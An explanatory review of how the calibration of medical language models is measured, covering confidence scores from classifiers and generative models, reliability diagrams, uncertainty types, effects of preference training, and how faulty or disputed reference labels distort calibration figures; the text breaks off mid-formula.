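# Calibration of medical language models: how it is measured and whether confidence scores predict errors

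## What it means for a medical language model to be calibrated

Language models are neural networks that learn from large bodies of text. In medicine, people use them to assign diagnosis codes to hospital notes, answer questions about drugs and symptoms, and suggest possible diagnoses. Many of these systems attach a confidence score to each output, a number from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 that users read as the chance that the output is correct. A model is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

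The confidence score matters because it can change what happens to the patient even when the answer stays the same. Sharma, Patel and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, give the example of a model whose top diagnosis is cancer. A probability of 0.91 calls for a different response from a probability of 0.54, since decisions about referral, biopsy and triage depend on the size of the risk. If the model reports 0.91 when the true probability is nearer 0.6, the doctor is acting on an overestimate of that risk. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* points out that scores that are too low also do damage, because they make a tool less useful and reduce trust in it.

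### Two uses and the models behind them

One common use is classification, in which a model assigns a clinical document one or more labels from a fixed list, such as whether the patient is likely to die in hospital or which of fifty common diagnosis codes apply. For this, researchers have mostly used encoders, networks that convert a whole passage into a set of numbers instead of writing new text. BERT is the best-known encoder. GatorTron has the same design, but its developers trained it on more than 90 billion words of clinical and biomedical text, according to *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (2025). To make a classifier, engineers add a small layer to the encoder, with one output per label, and fine-tune the result by training it on documents whose labels they already know. A fine-tuned encoder therefore produces a probability for every label, which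 it uses to choose the labels it assigns.

The other use is answering medical questions or proposing diagnoses in written text. Generative large language models do this, writing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some are general models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and others, such as Med42 and AlpaCare, are general models with further training on medical material. Generative models can also take in far more text than encoders. *Integrating Text and Time-Series into (Large) Language Models to Predict Medical Outcomes* (2025) gives the limit as 512 tokens (about a page of notes) for BioClinical BERT, a popular clinical encoder, and 128,000 tokens (a thick file) for Llama 3.1.

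Generative models also compute probabilities, but for the next token rather than for whether the answer is true. For example, "heart failure" and "congestive cardiac failure" are the same diagnosis, but a model can give them different probabilities because their tokens differ. A confidence score for a written answer therefore requires an extra step, such as asking the model for a numerical confidence rating or asking it the same question many times.

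A model's type doesn't strictly determine how it is used. Sharma and colleagues had generative models choose from short lists of diagnoses, and other researchers have fine-tuned encoders to answer multiple-choice exam questions. For calibration, the type of model matters less than whether the possible answers form a fixed list. If they do, anyone can check an output against the reference label, the answer that the test treats as correct. With free text, somebody first has to decide whether the answer and the reference label mean the same thing.

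### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model labels 100 referral letters about breathless patients as heart failure, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. It labels 54 of the 60 fairly clear letters correctly and 26 of the 40 harder ones, for a total of 80 correct labels. The table gives three sets of confidence scores that might accompany these same 100 labels.

| Confidence scores | 60 clearer letters (54 correct) | 40 harder letters (26 correct) | Average confidence |
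|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Flat | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The scores in the top row are calibrated, because 54 out of 60 is 90% and 26 out of 40 is 65%. The scores in the middle row are overconfident, meaning they are higher than the share of outputs that are correct. The model is no less accurate than in the top row, but its scores are misleading. A doctor who took the 0.95 at face value would expect 2 mistakes among the 40 harder letters, when there are actually 14.

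The overconfident scores still rank the letters usefully. A doctor with time to recheck only forty letters would take the forty with the lowest scores and find 14 of the model's 20 mistakes, the same as with the calibrated scores. Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones.

The flat scores have the opposite fault: they are perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.80 are correct, but they do not help find errors. Because every letter has the same score, using the scores to choose 40 letters for review is no better than choosing 40 at random, which would contain about 8 mistakes. A model can produce such scores by assigning its overall accuracy to every output.

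Overconfident scores are easier to repair than flat ones. Someone who has checked enough of the overconfident outputs can calibrate the scores by replacing 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.95 with 0.65. Relabelling does not help the flat scores, because they are the same for every letter.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

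$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's label, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. In words: take all the outputs with score $p$, and the share of them that are correct is $p$. No real model meets this exactly, and no finite test could confirm that one did, so in practice researchers estimate how far a model falls short.

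Medical statisticians studied calibration long before language models existed, in formulas that predict a patient's risk of disease. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish several levels of strictness. The loosest requires only that the average prediction match the overall rate, so a model can meet it even if its predictions are too high for hard cases and too low for easy ones. A stricter level requires predicted and observed rates to match at each predicted value, which is the condition in the formula above. The strictest requires them to match for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian. A model that meets the stricter level but not the strictest can be calibrated over a whole hospital and still be overconfident about its oldest patients, provided it is underconfident about others.

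They also give a case where calibration mattered more than ranking. Two British formulas, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In data on 2 million patients, they ranked patients by risk almost equally well, with areas under the curve of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

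In these two literatures, it is easy to confuse the probability in a risk formula, which refers to an event in the patient, with a confidence score, which refers to the model's output. A predicted 3% risk of death is a highly confident prediction of survival. "Discrimination" also has two meanings. For a model that predicts death in hospital, a high AUROC (the area under the curve just mentioned) usually means that patients who died had higher predicted risks than patients who lived. It doesn't show whether the model's correct predictions had higher confidence than its wrong ones, and a study can report the AUROC without having examined this. From here on, discrimination means how well confidence scores separate correct outputs from wrong ones.

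### How to read a reliability diagram

Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, which medical statisticians tend to call a calibration curve. To draw one, a researcher sorts the outputs into groups with similar confidence scores, then plots each group's average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its outputs that are correct on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it.

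For the referral letters, the calibrated scores give two points on the diagonal, at 0.90 and 0.65. The overconfident scores give one point slightly below the diagonal (confidence 0.99, accuracy 0.90) and another far below it (confidence 0.95, accuracy 0.65). The flat scores give a single point on the diagonal, at 0.80. This last diagram can look like the best of the three if a reader looks only at how close the points are to the diagonal, so it is also worth checking how widely they spread from left to right.

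Guo and colleagues note that the diagram also doesn't show how many outputs each point represents. A point far off the diagonal may represent half the test cases or three unusual ones, so careful papers also print a histogram of the confidence scores. Points based on few outputs are also noisy. For a precise curve in risk prediction, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without, but add that the right number needs more research.

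*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) objects that researchers mostly choose their groups ad hoc, and the choice can change the diagram. If the groups are ten equal ranges of the confidence scale, the overconfident scores of 0.99 and 0.95 both fall in the top range. The two points merge into one, at confidence 0.97 and accuracy 0.80, and the diagram no longer shows that the model is much worse on the harder letters.

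### Uncertainty from the case and uncertainty from the model

A low confidence score can have two different causes. One new letter might describe an elderly woman with breathlessness, crackles in both lungs and a slight fever, which fits heart failure and pneumonia about equally well. Another might describe a man with a rare lung disease that hardly appears in the model's training data and is not among its three labels. The model might give its top label a score of 0.5 in both cases.

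The uncertainty about the woman's letter comes from the case itself, because some patients who fit that description have heart failure and others have pneumonia. Even an ideal model would have to split its probability between the two. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) compares it to the toss of a fair coin, where no amount of training data allows a better forecast than 50%. The man's letter is uncertain because of the model, and training on more examples of the disease would reduce that uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) calls this epistemic uncertainty and defines it as the part due to lack of knowledge and to modelling from a finite sample of data.

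The remedies differ too. Sharma and colleagues argue that overlapping symptoms call for further testing, and that an atypical case calls for the model to defer, which in a clinic means handing the case to a person. The woman's letter lacks a fact about her. A senior doctor reading it would be stuck between the same two diagnoses, so passing it on gains little, but a chest X-ray or a blood test for heart strain may distinguish between them. (This is consistent with the coin example, because the test adds new information without changing the forecast from the old letter.) In the man's case, the model would have no good basis for interpreting a new test result. He needs a reader who knows diseases the model does not and can see that the right answer is missing from the list.

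When members of the public ask the questions, the ambiguity is often in the wording. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe "with my tablets" has not said which tablets, and the easiest way to find out is to ask. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) focuses on this kind of uncertainty and notes that many existing methods estimate only total uncertainty. An ordinary confidence score has the same limitation, because a score of 0.5 does not show whether the uncertainty comes from the wording or from something else.

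Unfamiliar cases do not reliably get low scores either. A classifier with three labels must divide its probability among them, and it may put 0.97 on one for a letter unlike anything in its training. Repeating the question does not reliably expose errors because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, a model can give the same wrong answer every time if all its attempts share a bias in the prompt or lack the same piece of evidence.

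### Where the test cases come from

Most of the studies in later sections draw on three sources of data.

MedQA is a set of questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 questions in English, each with four options, and set 1,273 aside for testing. Many of the questions describe a patient at some length and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment.

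*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is larger and has shorter questions. It contains about 194,000 four-option questions in 21 subjects, taken from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests for them. It is still used, for instance in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks.

MIMIC is a family of databases of anonymised patient records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The older version in common use, MIMIC-III, covers 38,597 adults in intensive care between 2001 and 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), adds the emergency department and holds records of 364,627 people from 2008 to 2022. Discharge summaries and radiology reports are released separately. Many studies use the diagnosis codes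 as reference labels. Trained staff assign these codes for billing after reading the signed notes from each stay (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*).

Many studies have used such data to measure how often models are right, but far fewer have checked the confidence scores. In *Large language models in healthcare*, Ferreira and Rosa (2026) reviewed 78 studies from a search that ran from January 2019 to April 2026. They found that only a minority reported calibration, though they do not say how many. Few studies measured whether a model declines to answer when it is uncertain. This neglect of calibration predates language models. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues complained that researchers who tested risk formulas checked calibration far less often than discrimination.

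## Getting a confidence score from the model

There are several ways to get a confidence score, and the choice affects what the number means as well as what it costs.

### Scores from a fine-tuned classifier

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per label. If only one label can be right, as with the three diagnoses for the breathless patients, a function called softmax turns the raw numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

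$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier picks the label with the largest probability, and that probability is the confidence score. For example, raw numbers of 3, 1 and 0 for three labels become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the classifier picks the first label with a confidence score of 0.844.

A hospital stay often needs several diagnosis codes, so their probabilities should not have to sum to 1. The classifier therefore applies a sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each raw number $z$ separately to get a probability $p$ for each code. Vazhentsev and colleagues take the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ as the confidence in the decision about each code, so a classifier that gives a code a probability of 0.04 leaves it off with a confidence of 0.96. This assumes that the classifier assigns codes with a probability of 0.5 or more. If the cut-off is 0.3, the classifier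 assigns a code with a probability of 0.4, but the formula returns 0.6, which is the confidence that the code does not belong.

Softmax and sigmoid scores require only the output probabilities and almost no extra computation, but Vazhentsev and colleagues warn that modern networks are often overconfident. Two other methods are meant to detect uncertainty that may not show in a single set of probabilities.

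Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step, which keeps the network from depending too heavily on any one part. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same document through the network perhaps 20 times, which produces 20 slightly different sets of probabilities. The highest average probability can serve as the confidence score, and the spread between runs provides extra information.

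Suppose every run gives one letter a probability of 0.5 for heart failure and 0.5 for pneumonia. For another letter, half the runs give 0.95 for heart failure and 0.05 for pneumonia, and the other half give the reverse. The averages are identical. To tell such letters apart, researchers use entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, 1 bit for an even split between two options and 2 bits for an even split among four. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) subtracts the average entropy of the separate runs from the entropy of their averaged probabilities. It is 0 for the letter on which all runs agree and 0.71 bits for the other. A high value suggests that the uncertainty comes from the model, while an even split in every run suggests that it comes from the case.

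Twenty runs take about twenty times as much computation as one, which Vazhentsev and colleagues consider a serious drawback in practice. The method also requires control over the network itself, which *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) calls open-box access. A hospital that rents a model through a company's programming interface (API) usually can't switch dropout on.

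Density scores are meant for cases like the man with the rare lung disease, to whom a three-label classifier might still give a score of 0.97. They measure how far a new document lies from the training documents. Just before its last layer, the classifier represents each document $x$ as a list of numbers, $h(x)$. For each label $c$, the engineer averages these lists over the training documents with that label, which gives a centre $\mu_c$. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the basic density scores, compares the new document with the nearest centre:

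$$U(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how widely the training documents spread in each direction, so a given gap counts for more in directions where they vary little. The calculation needs only one run of the network, but it requires access to the network's internal numbers and the training documents. Cases with large distances can be sent to a doctor. However, a distance can be any number from 0 upwards, so it must be compared with error rates before anyone can read it as a chance of error. A letter that fits two diagnoses equally well may still lie close to the training data, and distance alone can miss that ambiguity. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore combine density scores with the softmax probability in some of their methods.

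### One question, four scores

Suppose a tester asks a generative model to diagnose a 70-year-old man who wakes at night short of breath and has swollen ankles. The options are (A) heart failure, (B) pneumonia, (C) chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and (D) a clot in the lung. The tester asks ten times, and each time the model writes a few sentences of reasoning and then a letter. It chooses A seven times, B twice and C once. The table compares the scores from these ten answers with an invented token probability and stated confidence, both from one of the replies that chose A.

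| Score | Value | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.97 | The model's token probabilities | One reply |
| Stated confidence | 90 out of 100 | Text only | One reply and a few more words, or a second request |
| Sample consistency | 0.70 | Text only | Ten replies |
| Entropy of the answers | 1.16 bits | Text only | Ten replies, plus grouping if they are free text |

To get the token probability, the tester looks up the probability the model gave to "A" at the point where it wrote the letter. APIs that provide this usually return its natural logarithm, the log probability. Here the log probability is −0.03, so the probability is $e^{-0.03}$, or 0.97. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that also returns up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. These alternatives matter because some of the probability may go to tokens that are not option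 letters. If A has 0.60 and the other three letters share 0.15, rescaling the four to add up to 1 raises A's score from a raw 0.60 to 0.80. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, used the raw probability because it is the easiest for users to get. Other researchers rescale, so two studies can report different token probabilities for the same output.

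Sample consistency is the share of replies to a repeated question that agree with the most common answer. Replies differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most likely token, so repeated answers nearly always agree, however hard the question is. Ten replies give only a rough estimate of how often the model would choose an answer in the long run. If it would choose A 70% of the time, ten replies will contain between five and nine As about 92% of the time.

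In the example, the token probability of A (0.97) differs from the share of As (0.70) because the model reasons afresh for each sample. The 0.97 applies only to the last step of one line of reasoning, while the 0.70 also reflects how often the reasoning leads to another answer. If the model answered with a letter alone, at a temperature of 1, the share of As would approach the token probability of A, and sampling would only be a less efficient way to estimate it.

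The entropy of the ten answers is

$$-(0.7 \log_2 0.7 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) = 1.16 \text{ bits,}$$

or 0.80 with natural logarithms, which many papers use. Unlike sample consistency, entropy depends on how the minority answers are spread. Seven As and three Bs would still give a consistency of 0.70, but the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. Higher entropy means less confidence, and the scale does not run from 0 to 1. Dividing by the maximum of 2 bits and subtracting from 1 gives 0.42, which fits the scale but still isn't an estimate of the chance that A is correct.

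Without option letters, the tester has to decide which answers match. Suppose four replies are "heart failure", three "congestive cardiac failure", two "pneumonia" and one "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease". Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.85 bits and a consistency of 0.40. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning before calculating entropy, which lowers the entropy to 1.16 bits and raises the consistency to 0.70. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 replies per question and, for most types of answer, had a second language model reduce each reply to a short standard form and group the results. Grouping takes extra computation and can introduce errors, partly because the right groups depend on the task. "Heart failure" and "acute heart failure" might count as the same answer when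 a doctor is choosing a clinic but not when a coder is choosing a billing code.

### Three ways to ask for stated confidence

The prompt that uses the fewest tokens asks for the answer and the score in one reply. Bentegeac and colleagues told nine models to select a letter, rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and add no other comment. The models fill in the letter and score in a fixed sentence, so the score adds only a few tokens. But this format leaves no room for reasoning, and the model writes the score after it has chosen a letter.

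*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* used two prompts. In the first, the model had to explain its answer and choose a letter. The second repeated the question with the finished answer and requested a score. This method requires a second request, but it works on any finished answer, including one from another model. It also keeps the request for a score from affecting the reasoning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, cite evidence from mathematics that requesting the answer and score together can change the reasoning and make the answers less accurate. However, the second prompt was awkwardly worded. The instruction was to "rate the uncertainty of the proposed answer" on a scale where 100 meant definitely certain, so a model that took it literally could reverse the scale.

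In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked models to score all four options, with the scores adding up to 100. For the man with swollen ankles, a model might give A 65, B 20, C 10 and D 5. The doctor can then see which alternative to rule out first, which a single score doesn't show.

A score of 65 here means something different from a 65 from either of the other prompts. When four scores must add up to 100, the top one can't be lower than 25, whereas a model that rates a single answer can give it any score down to 0. The model also can't indicate that all four options are wrong. With two of the prompts, the model sees its own explanation before it gives the score, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may raise the score.

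Published confidence scores for the same models differ between prompts. With the one-reply prompt, the typical score was 100 for GPT-3.5 and at least 90 for GPT-4o. With a score for every option, the average was 82 for GPT-3.5 and 63 for GPT-4o. Some of that difference may come from the questions, since GPT-4o got 89% of them right in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues and 74% in the one by Omar and colleagues. Isolating the effect of the prompt would require asking the same model the same questions in all three ways.

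Models may use the scale differently even with identical prompts. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* therefore cautions that stated confidence is not a standardised measure, and that differences between models may partly reflect how they express certainty. A threshold of 90 that works for one model and prompt may be useless for another.

### Why the probability of a letter is not the probability of a disease

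A token probability of 0.97 for "A" is the probability that the letter comes next in this text, not the proportion of patients like this man who have heart failure. It depends on the other options and the wording as well as on the patient. If the tester replaced pneumonia with a more plausible diagnosis, the probability of "A" could fall, although the man's risk of heart failure would be the same. An exam question is also designed to have exactly one correct option, but a patient can have two of these diseases or none.

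Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether token probabilities could serve as disease probabilities. They turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text and asked two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 70B, whether each patient had a given disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. They then rescaled the probabilities of the two letters to add up to 1. Doctors who had reviewed the charts found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an arrhythmia in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The models' scores always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so they hardly varied between patients or between common and less common diseases.

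Gao and colleagues also asked the model how likely the patient was to have the disease. This is at least a question about the right quantity, but the answer is a predicted risk, not a confidence score.

### How training on human preferences distorts token probabilities

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then usually train it on example replies and on human preferences. To train on preferences, they often ask people which of two replies is better and adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer.

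In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after these later stages on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. The pre-trained model's token probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct, but the later training made the match much worse. A loss of ability doesn't explain the change, because both versions were about equally accurate on average on the report's multiple-choice exams.

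The cause is what each kind of training rewards. Suppose, in questions like the one about the man with swollen ankles, A is correct 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Pre-training penalises the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gives the three letters 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the average penalty is 1.16 bits. If it gives A 0.99 and the others 0.005 each, the average penalty is 2.30 bits. Pre-training therefore favours calibrated probabilities. Now suppose the model earns one point whenever it gives the answer people prefer, and people prefer the correct one. Choosing the letters in the proportions 70, 20 and 10 earns an average of 0.54 points per question, while always choosing A earns 0.70. This training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is correct only 70% of the time.

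Later research supports this account. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on general knowledge and mathematics, using the share of sampled answers with the same meaning as the confidence score. Pre-trained models that answered without written reasoning were nearly always well calibrated, even the small ones. Many models with further training were poorly calibrated, and most of these were overconfident. To find out which training stage was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pre-trained version and the one trained further on example replies were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that DPO gave the worst calibration of the four methods compared.

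The effect can be large on medical questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, after training on example replies and with DPO, had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 25.2 percentage points on MedMCQA. Rescaling the scores reduced it to 5.4. The effect varies by model. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to practice questions for the US medical licensing exam were correct 93% of the time when their average token probability was 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were correct only 55% of the time.

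### Models that reason at length

Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may state that the answer is heart failure before the model chooses a letter, so the model gives "A" a probability close to 1. That probability doesn't account for the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

Using the probabilities of all the tokens creates a different problem. If a reply has 500 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, multiplying them gives 0.007, which mostly reflects the length of the reply. Researchers therefore often take the geometric mean, which is 0.99. But if one of the 500 tokens decides between two diagnoses and has a probability of 0.5, the geometric mean only falls to 0.989. When Li and colleagues tested eight models on four sets of mathematics problems, scores of this kind had an average expected calibration error of 39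 percentage points. That figure may differ in medicine, but the arithmetic applies to any long reply.

Sample consistency avoids these problems because it compares only the final answers. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* applied it to the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The method takes a lot of computation, since the model must repeat all its reasoning for every sample, and the share of samples that agree is not automatically calibrated either. On school mathematics problems, Nakkiran and colleagues found that when pre-trained models reasoned in writing, their most common answer was almost always correct, even when it led by only a small margin. They argue that calibration depends on whether the model can predict its own likely answers before it writes the first token, which is difficult when the answer depends on long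 reasoning. They tested this by training small add-ons to predict each model's final answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easiest to predict this way were also the best calibrated.

Token probabilities are also not always available. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, can read all its token probabilities, but access with commercial models depends on the company. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a developer guide available in November 2026, requests must leave out the log-probability settings unless reasoning is off. Users cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they cannot get token probabilities from either model. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but a tester who does so is measuring the model without its reasoning.

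Users have also reported problems getting log probabilities from models that should provide them. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reports that with reasoning off, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives failed. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user report, says log probabilities came back empty whenever the request enforced a fixed JSON format, which is commonly used to make replies easy for software to read.

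The reports on log probabilities from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini concern older models. Bentegeac and colleagues left both out of their study because neither API gave log probabilities in May 2024. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 2.0 Flash got an error message that the model did not support them. Access can change with each release, so a tester who plans to rely on token probabilities should first send a trial request to the exact model version, with the reasoning setting and reply format that the clinic will use.

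## Choosing test cases and deciding what counts as an error

Testing a confidence score requires marking each output right or wrong against a reference label. Every calibration figure therefore depends on the labels as well as the model, and every source of labels contains mistakes.

### Where reference labels come from

Exam questions come with an answer key, but the key can be wrong. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, including MedQA and MedMCQA. All twelve were marked wrong on 107 of the questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same answer. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, but the key may also be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, checked the 107 keys and judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Other questions have no right answer. Physicians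 who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* found one that refers to a missing heart tracing and one whose four options are just the letters A to D.

Billing codes supply labels for thousands of hospital stays at no extra cost, but they tend to leave out diseases. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, explain that coders may record only diagnoses a doctor has written down, and cannot infer a disease from a test result or code a diagnosis marked "possible". They compared the codes in MIMIC-III with diagnoses that software had extracted from the discharge summaries, and estimated that common codes were under-assigned by up to 35%. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, found that accuracy varied widely across 280 studies that checked diagnosis codes against another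 source, usually the patient's chart. In the middle half of the results, the codes picked up 44% to 91% of the patients with a condition, and 59% to 91% of the patients with the code had the condition.

Chart review is slower but draws on the whole record. For *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, two trained reviewers both read half of the charts, and a physician settled their disagreements. But a reviewer can find only what is in the chart. Coders recoded 302 MIMIC hospital stays for *MDACE* (2023). More than 37% of the stays had no operative notes, which may be one reason the new codes agreed poorly with the old ones.

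Some questions, such as whether a chatbot's advice is good enough, have no record to check against, so testers ask experts. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians judge whether replies to health questions meet set criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

Testers also use a second language model as the judge. This works well when the judge is given the correct answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Sonnet 5 compare written answers with the answer key, and a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49. Finding errors without a key is harder. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked GPT-5 to look for factual errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. It found 71% of the errors that medical experts confirmed and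 80% of those that fact-checkers confirmed, while a single human annotator found about 20%. All three percentages are probably too high, because nobody counted the errors that both GPT-5 and the annotators missed.

The same study shows how much the labels matter. When Cecil and Freedman accepted only labels on which all the first annotators agreed, just 2% of the errors that GPT-5 flagged counted as real. After experts had reviewed the disputed passages, 90% did. (The experts read GPT-5's comments before their final decision, which may have swayed some of them.)

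Language models also help to build answer keys, with similar risks. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that some reference answers in MedCalc-Bench, a set of clinical score calculations, were wrong because of misread patient data or faulty formulas, and that some cases had no possible answer. The researchers suggest relabeling the impossible cases as "not available", so that a model gets credit for declining to answer.

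### How wrong labels make a calibrated model look overconfident

Suppose the model that sorted the referral letters labels 2,000 of them, with the same calibrated scores as before: 0.90 for 1,200 clearer letters and 0.65 for 800 harder ones. Suppose also that 5% of the reference labels are wrong, at random. The model labels 1,080 of the clearer letters correctly, but 54 of these have a wrong reference label, so the tester marks them as errors. The model gets the other 120 wrong, and 6 of these also have a wrong reference label. Each letter has only two possible wrong labels, so about 3 of the 6 reference labels will match the model's answer, and the tester will mark those answers as correct. The tester therefore counts 1,029 correct labels instead of 1,080.

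| Confidence score | Letters | Really correct | Counted as correct | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,200 | 1,080 (90%) | 1,029 (85.8%) | 4.2 points |
| 0.65 | 800 | 520 (65%) | 501 (62.6%) | 2.4 points |
| All (average 0.80) | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | 1,530 (76.5%) | 3.5 points |

The distortion is greatest at the highest confidence scores. Among 1,000 outputs with a calibrated score of 0.99, 10 are wrong, but the faulty labels make about 50 more look wrong. Roughly five of every six counted errors are therefore labeling mistakes, which a confidence score cannot predict.

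Consistent mistakes have a different effect, because a classifier that learns from them will reproduce them. If coders leave out a code for 35% of the patients who should have it, a classifier trained on their work may learn to give even clear-cut cases a probability of 0.65. It will appear perfectly calibrated when tested against codes from the same hospital, although it is predicting what the coders will record and underestimating the probability of disease.

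### When experts disagree

Suppose ten doctors read the earlier letter about the breathless elderly woman, and six choose heart failure while four choose pneumonia. A model that predicted the doctors' opinions perfectly would give heart failure a probability of 0.6. But if the tester uses the majority opinion as the reference label, heart failure counts as correct. Over many such letters, the model would be marked right every time with a confidence of 0.6, so it would look underconfident by 40 percentage points. To look calibrated, it would have to report 1.0, which would hide the doctors' disagreement.

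Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration against the majority label loses its meaning when people disagree about the answer. They tested this on about 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. A hypothetical model that reproduced the split of votes on every pair had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 25 percentage points. RoBERTa, a language model that got about a quarter of the pairs wrong, had an ECE of 14 points. Rescaling RoBERTa's scores reduced its ECE to 3 points but brought the scores only slightly closer to the human votes.

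Taking the majority vote distorts calibration more than having one label per case does. If 60% of doctors would diagnose heart failure from each letter, the majority label is always heart failure, and a model with a confidence of 0.6 looks underconfident. If one randomly chosen doctor labels each letter instead, the label will be heart failure about 60% of the time, and a confidence of 0.6 is calibrated. This test measures how well the model predicts what a doctor would say, but it can't show which letters doctors disagree on.

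Baan and colleagues propose collecting many labels per case and comparing the model's probabilities with the whole distribution. Their strictest measure is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |f_c - \pi_c|,$$

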